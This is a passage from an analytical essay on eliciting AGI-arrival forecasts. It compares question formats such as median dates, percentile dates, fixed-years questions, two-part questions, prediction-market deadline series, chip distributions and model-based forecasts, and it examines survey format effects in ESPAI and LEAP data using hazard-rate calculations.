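| 2050 | 58% | 1.6% a year |
| 2088 | 90% | 3.8% a year |
| 2100 | 93% | 3.0% a year |

The percentile answers alone would have given a nearly constant hazard of 4.2% a year up to 2039 and 3.3% a year from then until 2088. The six answers together show a lower hazard in the 2040s. F4 may have had a reason to expect this, but more likely the two sets of questions drew out slightly different beliefs, since 58% by 2050 looks low given 50% by 2039. A follow-up question could have settled the matter, but with only three answers nobody would have known to ask it.

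The same table of forecasts shows why probabilities for far dates are useful. Two forecasters entered "N/A" for the 90% date and gave probabilities of 78% and 80% by 2100. A third also gave 80% by 2100 but named 2250 as the 90% date. If the group had asked only for percentiles, readers could not have told how close to 90% the first two forecasters' probabilities came by 2100.

### Whether it will happen, then when

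With a two-part question, forecasters can express doubt about whether an event will happen separately from their view of when. In LEAP's Wave 8, panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then said when they expect this to happen, if it does. The first answer is an ordinary probability because it concerns a majority verdict rather than an expected share of votes. LEAP's earlier question about scenarios did not provide such probabilities.

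The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI has arrived. Assuming that happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute headlined this as a median forecast of AGI by 2050, but that median is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% gives overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

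| Date | Chance by then, supposing AGI before 2100 | Overall chance by then | Average rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% a year |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% a year |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% a year |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% a year |

The overall curve reaches 50% at about 2057, seven years after the headline date. The two curves differ more in shape than in date. Treating the conditional figures as the whole forecast gives rates of 2.2%, 3.7% and 4.6% a year, which climb without limit as 2100 approaches because those figures assume AGI arrives by then. The overall rate is roughly flat and then declines a little. A planner who relied on the conditional rates would think that the danger, or the opportunity, becomes more pressing every year, which the experts' answers don't support.

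Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, with a conditional median date of 2047. This works out to a 40% chance by 2047, three years before the experts reach that level.

Multiplying published medians gives only an approximation, because the panelist with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three panelists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 40%, 95% and 80%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes this century, at 90%, 50% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' own overall probabilities for 2050 are 36%, 47.5% and 16%, with a median of 36%. The institute has each panelist's pair of answers, so it could multiply each pair and then take the median, which would be better than the table above.

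Respondents may also overlook that the second part assumes AGI will arrive. A panelist whose true overall median is 2050 might enter 2050 there. Multiplying by 80% then counts her doubt twice and gives her a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 instead of 50%. Researchers can't detect this error from her answers, but the survey can prevent it by showing her the product ("this means you think AGI is 40% likely by 2050") and asking whether she agrees.

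This question has two smaller limits. The remaining 20% combines people's belief that AGI will come after 2100 with their belief that it will never come, which hardly matters for a ten-year plan but does for a very long one. The post also describes the event inconsistently, because the body sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of professionals, as they performed in 2025, while a footnote refers to "the top human performance". Anyone quoting the dates should quote the definition in the body.

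The two-part format works best for events that many respondents doubt will ever happen. When nearly everyone is sure the event will happen eventually, the first part adds little, and respondents may misread the supposition.

### Deadlines on prediction markets

A dated binary series splits the curve into yes-or-no questions, one for each deadline. Prediction markets naturally produce such series. Each contract pays a dollar if the event happens before its deadline, so its price in cents is roughly the market's probability in percent.

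Kalshi, one of the largest real-money markets, has a series on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) lists the series' prices on March 28, 2026. The last column is the points added divided by the remaining probability, as for any other cumulative curve.

| Deadline | Price | Implied chance since the previous deadline, if none before |
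|---|---|---|
| Before April 1, 2028 | 51% | |
| Before July 1, 2028 | 48% | −6% |
| Before January 1, 2029 | 56% | 15% |
| Before January 1, 2030 | 57% | 2% |
| Before January 1, 2031 | 62% | 12% |

The announcement can't be less likely to come by a later deadline than by an earlier one, so the negative figure is an error. In theory a trader could profit from it. Buying "no" on April 2028 for 49 cents and "yes" on July 2028 for 48 cents costs 97 cents. The pair pays at least a dollar, and two dollars if the announcement comes between April and June.

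The contradiction can persist even when traders act sensibly. The guaranteed gain is only three cents, and the trader has to wait two years for it, a return of about 1.5% a year. A fee of a cent and a half on each contract would wipe it out. The listed prices may also be those of the last trades, which other traders may no longer be offering.

The long wait for a payout makes the prices for later dates a less reliable guide to what traders believe, even where those prices don't contradict one another. If a trader thinks the chance of an announcement before 2031 is 70% and the market price is 62 cents, her expected profit is 13% over nearly five years, or about 2.6% a year. If she can earn more than that elsewhere at less risk, she has no reason to trade, and the price can stay eight points below her estimate.

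Small errors in price also cause large errors in hazard. The series puts the chance of an announcement during 2029 at 2%, while the figures on either side are 15% and 12%. If the "before 2030" contract had traded one cent higher, the 2% would have nearly doubled. Prices that move by several cents without any news therefore can't give reliable year-by-year hazards. Octagon AI, which publishes reports on prediction markets, recorded such moves in the contract with the July 1, 2026 deadline. The price fell from 14% to 6% on April 5 and returned to 14% the next day, and the site found no research to explain either move. With less than three months left, these moves took the implied rate from above 60% a year to about 26% and back.

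Even a well-behaved series gives probabilities only for the event named in its rules. According to Octagon AI, the Kalshi contract requires a company to announce AGI officially in "specific, explicit phrasing". A company could make such an announcement for publicity, or build the system and call it something else. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists a related series that depends on an announcement by OpenAI alone, with OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome. The listed prices, which carry no date, are 15% for an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

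These prices do form a coherent curve. The implied hazard is 13% a year from 2027 through 2029, although the probability added each year falls from 11 to 9 percentage points. *Forecasting AGI*, an essay comparing markets and forecasting platforms, praises the shape of a cumulative curve from Manifold, where people bet with play money. The probability rises fast at first and more slowly after 2029, which the essay attributes to AGI proving harder than expected and governments having had time to coordinate. Those are good reasons for a falling hazard, but a slowing cumulative curve is weak evidence that traders expect one, since the OpenAI series also slows while its hazard stays constant.

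Comparing markets can also mislead because their rules differ. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. The first figure is about a company's statement and the second about a capability, so neither corrects the other. The same article mentions that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in the previous week. Traders tend to put their money on questions that will resolve soon, rather than on distant ones such as an AGI contract for 2031.

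A survey can use the series format without the trading. Respondents who see all the deadlines in order on one screen can notice if they have given a lower probability for arrival by July than by April. If different people answer different deadlines, or the same people answer them weeks apart, the kind of contradictions seen on Kalshi will return.

### Whole distributions

The remaining approach is to have respondents state the entire curve. The simplest version needs only a table and some counters. The respondent gets 20 chips, each worth 5%, and distributes them among periods that cover every possible future, including "later or never". Here is an invented example:

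| Period | Chips | Chance if it has not happened before | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 of 20 = 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 2 | 2 of 19 = 11% | 11% |
| 2029–2030 | 3 | 3 of 17 = 18% | 9% |
| 2031–2035 | 4 | 4 of 14 = 29% | 7% |
| 2036–2045 | 4 | 4 of 10 = 40% | 5% |
| 2046–2100 | 3 | 3 of 6 = 50% | 1% |
| After 2100 or never | 3 | | |

The hazard for any period is easy to calculate, since it is the number of chips in that period divided by the number in that period and everything below it. The probabilities automatically add up to 100%, and the respondent can see her whole forecast while she adjusts it. The drawback is that the forecast is coarse. If each chip is worth 5%, she can give 2027 a chance of 0%, 5% or 10%, but nothing in between. The choice of periods can also affect the answer, because someone with no strong view may put a few chips in each. Splitting 2031–2035 into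 single years could draw more chips to those years, so the organizers should try more than one set of periods.

Respondents can instead shape a smooth curve on a screen. The forecasting platform Metaculus collects date forecasts this way and publishes the quartiles of the combined forecast. In mid-2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people gave a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system, with half the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. This implies an average hazard rate of about 15% a year between the first quartile and the median, and 12% between the median and the third quartile.

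Metaculus also records the probability beyond each end of the scale. In July 2020 it opened a question asking what date top forecasters would give, two years later, for the first AGI, and 81 people answered. Their combined curve had quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040, with 3.4% of the probability before the earliest date allowed and 1.1% after the latest, 2110. The top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030. The quartiles alone would have shown only that this fell in the earliest quarter of the forecast. With the full curve, Metaculus could score how much probability people had put near that date.

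Much of this is lost if the organizers publish only one summary number. Manifold has a market on the year in which an AI system could first pass a demanding Turing test, and its page gives most prominence to the mean year. Manifold's *AGI When?* showed 2046 on one occasion, and Manifold showed 2036 for the same market on another. A mean can differ by ten years because traders have revised the whole forecast, or because a few of them moved the price of the last years on the list, so the difference doesn't show how much the hazard for the next three years changed.

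The third way to get a whole curve is to build a model and ask for its inputs. The shortest example comes from Lifland and colleagues in August 2026. They start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Their simple model assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace until it is high enough for an Automated Coder:

time to arrival = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

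Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would move the date to November 2027, and one of 7 months would move it to early 2029. If the doubling time were still 5 months but the present uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers something like a lower bound, the date would be spring 2030.

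If a forecaster gives a probability distribution for each input instead of a single value, the result is a distribution of dates. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses this method with a much longer chain of steps. It tracks computing power, human labor and AI's own contribution to research as AI automates coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

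Simulated dates make the hazard easy to calculate by counting arrivals. If 1,000 runs include 100 arrivals in 2027 and 180 in 2028, the hazard for 2028 is 180 out of the 900 runs with no arrival before then, or 20%. Forecasters can also take new evidence into account by discarding runs that don't match it. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched a new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI progress. Even their most aggressive version had given a speedup that large a probability under 4%, so the remaining runs were ones the model's builders had thought improbable, which is a reason to read the filtered curve cautiously. They presented it alongside several cruder extrapolations before giving their own view.

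Forecasters who use a model still rely on judgment, but they apply it to the model's inputs and structure rather than directly to the dates. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It argues for modeling because readers can see which guesses most affect the result, and because its best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Both points seem fair, but changes in how the group modeled AI's contribution to research moved its dates for full coding automation more than the new evidence of 2025 did. A curve with a value for every month can therefore look much better supported than it is.

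For this reason the authors do not publish the model's output as their forecast. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also moved his 90% date from 2062 to 2085. With the median at mid-2032, the later 90% date lowers the average hazard rate between the two dates from 5.5% to 3.1% a year. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the curve on both sides. Anyone running a model-assisted elicitation should record both the model's curve and the adjusted one, with the reasons for the difference, so that later readers can check whether the model or the adjustment was wrong.

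### Asking for the hazard itself

All the formats so far measure the hazard indirectly. An organizer can also ask for it directly: "If it has not happened by the start of 2030, what is the chance that it happens during 2030?" Suppose a respondent gives 5% for 2028, 8% for 2029 and 12% for 2030. Her answers imply that the chance of arrival within the three years is 1 − (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.88), or 23%.

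ESPAI, LEAP's Wave 8 question and the Samotsvety exercise all asked for points on a cumulative curve instead. Davidson's work on semi-informative priors comes closer, because his headline figure is the chance of AGI by 2036 given that none had arrived by the end of 2020. But he calculated that figure with a model, and a respondent who has to estimate one by judgment faces some difficulties that he didn't.

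The respondent has to imagine that the event has not happened by 2030. Progress may have slowed, governments may have stepped in, or the event may just be a few months late. Her answer should average over these possibilities, weighted by how likely each would be, but one vivid possibility can easily dominate it. The survey should not give a reason for the delay, since "if technical problems delay it past 2030" is a different question.

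A respondent may also give the chance that the event happens in 2030, ignoring the condition that it hasn't happened earlier. This makes little difference in the first few years but matters more later. For example, Ann's constant hazard of 5.6% a year implies only a 3% chance that the event happens in year twelve. If she answers 3%, her implied hazard for that year will be about half what she believes.

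Small errors in yearly probabilities also build up. A respondent who means 1.5% a year but rounds it to 2% implies a 45% chance of arrival within 30 years instead of 36%. She is unlikely to notice, since both yearly figures look reasonable.

All three problems get worse for more distant years, so direct questions work best for the next few years and as a check on answers given in another form. They are also easy to score. Each question applies only if the event has not happened before its year begins, and it is then an ordinary one-year forecast that resolves at the end of that year.

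### Which questions to combine

| Format | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Demand on the respondent | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | Average hazard up to one date | How the chance divides before that date, and everything after it | One number | Quick comparison of groups |
| Percentile dates | Points across the whole curve | Chances for particular years, and "never" unless there is a box for it | Three dates | When nobody knows which years matter |
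| Fixed-years question | Probabilities on chosen dates | The curve beyond the last date | Three or more probabilities | Plans with known deadlines, and scoring |
| Two-part question | Chance by a far date, and the timing if it happens | Whether the rest means late or never | Keeping a supposition in mind | Events that many people doubt |
| Dated binary series on a market | A price for each deadline | Reliable yearly hazards, especially far ahead | Money held for years | Frequent readings of near deadlines |
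| Chips or a drawn curve | The whole distribution | Detail finer than the periods offered | A tool and some practice | Small expert panels |
| Model-assisted forecast | The whole distribution, given the model | Whether the model is right | A view on every input | Specialists who will revise it |
| Direct hazard question | The hazard in the years asked about | All other years | Imagining a past without the event | Checking the next few years |

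If each panel member can spare half an hour, a sensible plan is to ask first for the probability that the event happens before 2100 and the probability that it never happens. Each member then gives the probability that it happens by each of about five dates, spaced further apart over time, such as the ends of 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2050. Next, each member gives 10%, 50% and 90% dates, with "never" available for each, and answers one direct hazard question about a near year. Members should see the yearly hazards that their answers imply only after that, in a table they can change, because seeing the table earlier would mean the direct question was no longer an independent check. The organizers should keep both the original and revised answers.

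The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats shift answers in different directions, and whichever main block comes first may influence answers to the other. Half the panel should therefore start with the fixed-years questions and half with the fixed-probabilities questions.

A survey of thousands of people can't ask for this much. If it has room for only three numbers, the best ones for a hazard curve are probably the chances of arrival by the end of the planning period, by about ten years after that, and by 2100. Suppose a plan ends in 2030 and a respondent answers 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 80% by 2100. Her first two answers give a hazard for the years the plan covers and another for the decade after it. The third gives a fair idea of how much of her doubt is about whether the event will happen at all.

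## How much the question format changes the answer

Survey respondents tend to put AI milestones later when asked for the probability of arrival by given years (the fixed-years format) than when asked for the years by which arrival reaches given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities format). A respondent with a settled cumulative curve would give the same curve in either format. ESPAI has compared the two by randomly assigning half of its respondents to each. In 2023, the two groups' median dates for HLMI were 17 years apart.

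### The 2023 experiment

Each 2023 respondent had an equal chance of getting either format and kept it for every timing question, which Grace and colleagues arranged to avoid confusing people. In the fixed-probabilities group, 875 people gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years group, 837 people gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The 40, where the other timing questions had 50, was a mistake in the 2016 survey that later rounds kept so that results would stay comparable.)

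The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves within each group. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years in the fixed-years group. Counting from 2023, those dates are 2040 and 2057, and the average hazard rates up to them are 4.1% and 2.0% a year.

The published date for HLMI, 2047, combines the answers from both question formats. Grace and colleagues weighted the formats equally because they do not know which is more accurate. With only one format, the headline date from the same population in the same month would have been 2040 or 2057.

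The gap between formats is larger than two other differences in the survey. The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The format gap doesn't explain the change between rounds, because both rounds used both formats. Grace and colleagues also tested that change within the fixed-probabilities group alone and found that the time to a 50% chance of HLMI had shrunk by about 12 years (confidence interval 8 to 17).

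The gap between formats also appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting is not the cause. Adamczewski gives the example of when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. In the fixed-years group, the median chance of this by 2043 was 50%. In the fixed-probabilities group, about 85% of people gave 2043 or earlier as the date by which the chance would reach 50%. The median view in the first group was therefore close to the latest views in the second. The gap was even wider at high probabilities. The fixed-years group's median chance for 2073 was 90%, while at least 85% of the other group gave a 90% date before then.

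For full automation of labor (FAOL), the gap between the two formats at the low end of the curve was smaller but in the same direction. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group said the chance would reach 10% in 40 years. In the fixed-years group, the median chance at 50 years was 10%.

### The other rounds

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers from the first round. The fixed-probabilities and fixed-years groups can be compared directly wherever the first group's median date matches a date the second group was asked about.

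| Event (2016 survey) | Horizon | Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver automated | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver automated | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Surgeon automated | 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon automated | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| Retail salesperson automated | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| AI researcher automated | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| FAOL | 50 years | 10% | 3% |
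| HLMI | 40 years | 50% | 30% |

The fixed-years group gave the lower figure in seven of the eight rows and the same figure in the other, truck drivers at ten years. The largest gap was a factor of five, for AI researchers at fifty years.

The 2022 answers about HLMI showed the same effect, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* also reports it among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who answered similar questions while the team was preparing the first survey. The 2024 round should provide a fourth comparison. In October 2025, AI Impacts said its results were "coming soon". AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the team keeps all its question variants from round to round because earlier answers proved sensitive to them.

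### What a comparison between groups leaves open

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the format must have caused nearly all of the difference. But nobody answered about HLMI in both formats, so the experiment can't show that any individual respondent was inconsistent. Every respondent might have given dates twice as far away under the other format, or most might have given the same curve either way while a minority changed theirs by a very large amount. The group averages could look the same in both cases, though in the second a survey could find the respondents whose answers changed and ask them to reconsider.

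The experiment also can't show which format gives better forecasts, since HLMI had not arrived when people answered. More generally, Grace and colleagues conclude that if a seemingly unimportant difference in a question changes the answers this much, even the average of many answers may be a poor guide to the truth.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) write in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the first report on ESPAI, that psychologists had found differences between the fixed-year and fixed-probability formats but had given no clear guidance on which is more accurate. They add that psychologists mostly use the equivalent of fixed years, while earlier AI surveys used fixed probabilities.

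One experiment outside AI does favor fixed values. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had participants build up a distribution through a series of comparisons. Participants worked either from a fixed probability, displayed on a wheel, to the matching value, or from a fixed value to its probability. Fixing the value gave slightly but consistently better results on accuracy, precision and whether the cumulative curve rose as it should. It was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it. This is a weak reason to lean toward fixed-years questions, because the advantage was small and making repeated comparisons is quite different from typing three numbers into a form.

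### Is the effect systematic?

*Chance date bias* calls the evidence for the effect "modest". *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) objected that the 2016 survey offered no statistical analysis to support a difference between formats, but the supplement to the 2017 paper contains a regression that predicts each respondent's median time to HLMI from question format, gender, seniority, citations and region. Fixed-probabilities respondents gave times about 29% shorter, with a p-value of 0.044. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 1% shorter to 49% shorter, so the first round alone left the size of the effect very uncertain. The 2023 experiment, in which some 1,700 people answered about HLMI, is much better evidence.

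The second doubt came up in an online discussion of how the 2016 forecasts had turned out. One participant compared the formats on ten of the survey's narrow tasks and found that the fixed-years group gave later dates for five, equal dates for three and earlier dates for two. According to AI Impacts' published medians, the group's date for one of the five, transcribing speech, was earlier rather than later, which makes the pattern even weaker.

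The published medians cover all 32 tasks in that survey. For 15 of them, the fixed-probabilities group's median put the 50% point exactly ten years away. The fixed-years group's median chance within ten years was below 50% for seven of these tasks, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three, so the doubt is reasonable at that point on the curve.

The pattern is much clearer at higher probabilities. For 26 of the 32 tasks, the fixed-years group was still below 90% at a date by which the other group had already reached it. The reverse is true for two tasks, and the medians don't show which group reached 90% first for the remaining four. So for tasks that people expect soon, the format changes the late part of the curve much more than the middle. *Chance date bias* likewise describes the fixed-years curves as "a little flatter".

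A flatter cumulative curve implies a different hazard curve even when the median is the same. In 2016 both groups thought it 50% likely that machines could replace truck drivers within ten years, an average hazard rate of 6.9% a year. For the following ten years, the fixed-probabilities group's medians imply 16.1% a year, while the fixed-years group's still imply 6.9%. An analyst who had only the fixed-probabilities answers would report that the hazard more than doubles, and might attribute the rise to steadily accumulating computing power and data, while one who had only the fixed-years answers would report a constant hazard. Neither shape is safe to interpret unless both formats produce it.

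For more distant events, the fixed-years group's forecasts are later at the low-probability end of the curve as well. The probabilities it gave for automating surgeons within 10 years and for FAOL within 50 years were half or less of the other group's. A good explanation has to account for both patterns.

### Possible explanations

Respondents may anchor on the dates in a fixed-years question, taking them as hints about what range is reasonable. This could add to the effect of the format for near events, but it doesn't explain the effect for distant ones. A respondent who expects robots to fold laundry in five years sees 10, 20 and 50 on the screen and may conclude that the task is harder than she thought. Someone who expects full automation in 150 years should take a last date of 50 years as a hint that it will come sooner, and raise her probability. In the 2016 answers, however, the fixed-years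 group gave lower chances at 50 years for both FAOL and AI researchers.

Some people may also treat the dates as separate periods and divide 100% among them. Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first ten years, a 30% chance in the next ten and a 50% chance in the twenty after that. Her cumulative answers should be 20%, 50% and 100%. If she enters 20%, 30% and 50% instead, the analyst will think her 50% date is 40 years away when she meant 20.

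The 2023 data contain direct evidence that this happens. A cumulative chance can't fall as the date gets later, but the chances for separate periods can, and Grace and colleagues removed 555 sets of answers that fell. They removed another 117 sets that added up to 100% from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere in the survey. That is less than 4% of all the sets they collected. (Another passage in the same appendix counts 7 people whose answers added up to 100%, instead of 67.) The filter can't catch someone whose shares always rise, like the respondent above. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone could count how many remaining sets add up to exactly 100% and see how far the group's median date moves without them.

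This misreading probably explains only part of the gap. For most of the narrow tasks in 2016, the three median probabilities added up to far more than 100%. For truck drivers, they were 50%, 75% and 95%. Few of those respondents can have been splitting 100% across the three answers, yet the late part of the curve still differed between formats.

The 0% median for FAOL within ten years probably comes from respondents rounding small probabilities to zero. Such rounding could matter for distant events, because respondents only have to give probabilities that small in the fixed-years format. Some people do use decimals, since the 2016 group's median for FAOL within 20 years was 0.01%. But rounding can only affect the bottom of the curve, so it doesn't explain why the fixed-years group gave retail salespeople 60% within 20 years when the other group gave 90%.

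The explanation that best fits the top of the curve is that the two question formats carry different assumptions. ESPAI's fixed-years question asks how likely it is that a task "will be feasible within the next" ten years, which leaves room for any amount of doubt. The fixed-probabilities question asks "how many years until" the task will be feasible with a high chance, which assumes that the chance will get that high at some point. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that it never happens has no 90% date. She could type "never", which the 2023 analysts accepted and coded as 100 million years, but because the question asks for a number of years, she may enter one instead. If she enters 50, her curve will be steeper than her beliefs justify.

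People's tendency to give ranges that are too narrow would have a similar effect. Psychologists have long found that when people give a range that should contain the truth 80% of the time, the truth falls outside it far more often than one time in five. The 10% and 90% dates are the ends of such a range. Narrow ranges can't be the whole explanation, though, because they would make the 10% date too late and so lower the chance in the early years. For surgeons, the fixed-probabilities group gave the higher chance in the first ten years.

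A small experiment could distinguish between these last two explanations. Half of the people answering fixed-probabilities questions would see a box marked "never" beside each date, and the other half would not. If the box shrinks the gap at the 90% point, the question's wording was leading people to assume the event would happen. If it doesn't, overly narrow ranges become the more likely cause.

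### "Live to" and "die by"

The closest parallel to forecasting when transformative AI will arrive may be forecasting one's own death, which is also a single event with an unknown date. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked some people for their chance of living to various ages and others for their chance of dying by those ages. For any age, the two chances should add to 100%. Across three studies with about 2,300 respondents, the "live to" wording produced life expectancies seven to nine years longer than the "die by" wording.

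One plausible reason is that each question brings different evidence to mind. Someone asked about living to 85 may think of a healthy grandmother, while someone asked about dying by 85 may think of their own blood pressure.

Both wordings in that research fixed the ages and asked for probabilities. One asked for the chance of surviving to a given age, S(t), and the other for the chance of dying by it, F(t), so the research didn't compare ESPAI's two formats. ESPAI asks everyone about arrival, so a "die by" effect can't explain the gap between its groups, but it could be making both groups' forecasts too early without anyone noticing. If people answer questions about HLMI as they do questions about death, asking for the chance that it will *not* exist by a given year would lead to later forecasts.

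It would cost very little to test this by asking one group for the probability that HLMI exists by the end of 2035 and another for the probability that it still doesn't. If the first group said 40% and the second said 70%, which implies a 30% chance of arrival, the average hazard rate over the nine years from the start of 2027 would be 5.7% a year with the first wording and 4.0% with the second. The survival wording is at least as natural a way to ask about the hazard, because the hazard is conditional on the event not having occurred yet.

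### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest effect of answer format in this area comes from a question about extinction. In a 2023 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, people completed the phrase "1 in X" after seeing ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%.

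With the new scale and examples, the median respondent rated extinction as less likely than a given baby becoming president. Because both changed at once, this comparison can't show which mattered more. The examples may have taught people how small probabilities work, or they may have anchored the answers. A respondent who has just read the odds of being struck by lightning or becoming president could reasonably infer that the researchers expect a similarly small number.

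The same effect may also occur in forecasts of AI's arrival. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, was surprised by the size of the effect. The employee expected it to be smaller among the experts and superforecasters in the main study, because most of the experts already had settled views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities.

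The AI Impacts *FAQ* defends the answers of the ESPAI respondents, whose median chance of extinction or something similarly bad is also about 5%. It argues that rounding can't produce a 5, because someone who believes 0.0001% and feels she has to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1. It adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest, when more thought should have lowered the numbers. These are good arguments against simple rounding, but weaker ones against the possibility that some people use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". The *FAQ* also points out that its author knows of only one observation of the effect, and that even if it proves common, the lower numbers aren't necessarily more reliable.

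Most answers about transformative AI lie between 10% and 90%, where an odds scale can change them less. The exception is the first few years of a skeptic's hazard curve, where someone who types 1% for next year might write 1 in 1,000 if the form asked for odds. Allowing odds for early years is still worthwhile, but every respondent should see the same scale and examples unless the organizers vary them deliberately. The organizers could find out what caused the drop in the extinction question by randomly assigning people to four versions: percentages or odds, each with or without examples.

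### Building the comparison into a survey

The simplest precaution is to split the sample randomly between formats, as ESPAI does. This requires nothing extra from each respondent and shows how much the forecast depends on the question format. However, each format gets only half the answers, which matters little with 1,700 people but a good deal with a panel of 40.

Every member of a small panel should answer in both formats, as Samotsvety's forecasters did. A randomly chosen half should start with each format. The two groups' first answers can then be compared before either group has seen the other format, and comparing each person's first and second answers shows how much they differ between formats.

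Leaving weeks or months between the two blocks would make people less likely to remember their first answers, but their opinions may change in the meantime. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, some of whom had also answered in 2016. The repeat respondents' combined 50% date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, while the date from the main samples moved only from 2058 to 2060. If the organizers had switched everyone to the other format in 2019, they could have mistaken a change of mind for an effect of the question format.

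Organizers can also test whether the choice of deadlines influences people's answers. One half of the fixed-years group could answer for 5, 10 and 20 years ahead and the other half for 10, 20 and 40. Both halves would give probabilities for 10 and 20 years, which should agree if the choice of deadlines doesn't matter. With about 420 people in each half and a spread among individual answers of 26 percentage points (typical for probability questions of this kind), a survey would have a good chance of detecting a five-point shift.

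A report should give the results for each format separately, alongside any combined figure and its weights. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) does this for a related question, whether AI systems will have experiences of their own. It asked AI researchers and members of the public to predict how both groups would answer, and it gives the mean, median and spread for each format. When members of the public predicted the answers of other members of the public, the median probability was 40% and the mean was 44%. When they answered with dates instead, the median was 2050, but a few very late dates pulled the mean up to 2118. Reporting only the means would make the typical date answer look much later than it was.

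The same table shows that some comparisons hold in both formats. Members of the public expected AI researchers to give higher probabilities than the public (medians of 50% against 40%) and earlier dates (2035 against 2050). This makes the direction of the difference easier to trust than either format's exact figures.

Comparisons between surveys should also keep the question format the same. When AI Impacts compared its 2016 results with those of earlier surveys, it used only its fixed-probabilities answers, because the earlier surveys had used that format. An organizer who wants to change format should use both the old and new formats for at least one round. If ESPAI had used only fixed-probabilities questions in 2023 and only fixed-years questions in the next round, the time to a 50% chance of HLMI could have appeared to double even if no one had changed their mind.

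More evidence may come from LEAP. In November 2025 one of its authors, replying under Bouchard's post, wrote that the panel's surveys include tests of framing and of the "elicitation environment", and that the institute would share more about them. Because LEAP questions the same people every month, it is well placed to measure how much one person's forecast changes when only the question changes, which ESPAI's design can't do.

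## Building one respondent's curve and checking that it is consistent

Either question format gives a few points, usually three, on each respondent's cumulative curve. To turn these into a hazard curve, the organizers have to fill in the years between the points. They also have to make sure the respondent's answers are consistent, because a curve drawn through contradictory points doesn't represent anyone's beliefs.

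### Average hazard between the answers

The safest first step is to use the average-rate formula, which turns each pair of neighboring answers into one rate without fitting a curve or assuming anything about how the hazard changes between them. The table below shows the results for the median answers about HLMI in ESPAI's 2023 round, which Adamczewski tabulates. ESPAI published the answers but no hazard rates.

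| Format | Years from the survey | Cumulative probability | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 0 to 5 | 0% to 10% | 2.1% a year |
| | 5 to 20 | 10% to 50% | 3.9% a year |
| | 20 to 50 | 50% to 90% | 5.4% a year |
| Fixed years | 0 to 10 | 0% to 10% | 1.1% a year |
| | 10 to 20 | 10% to 30% | 2.5% a year |
| | 20 to 40 | 30% to 50% | 1.7% a year |

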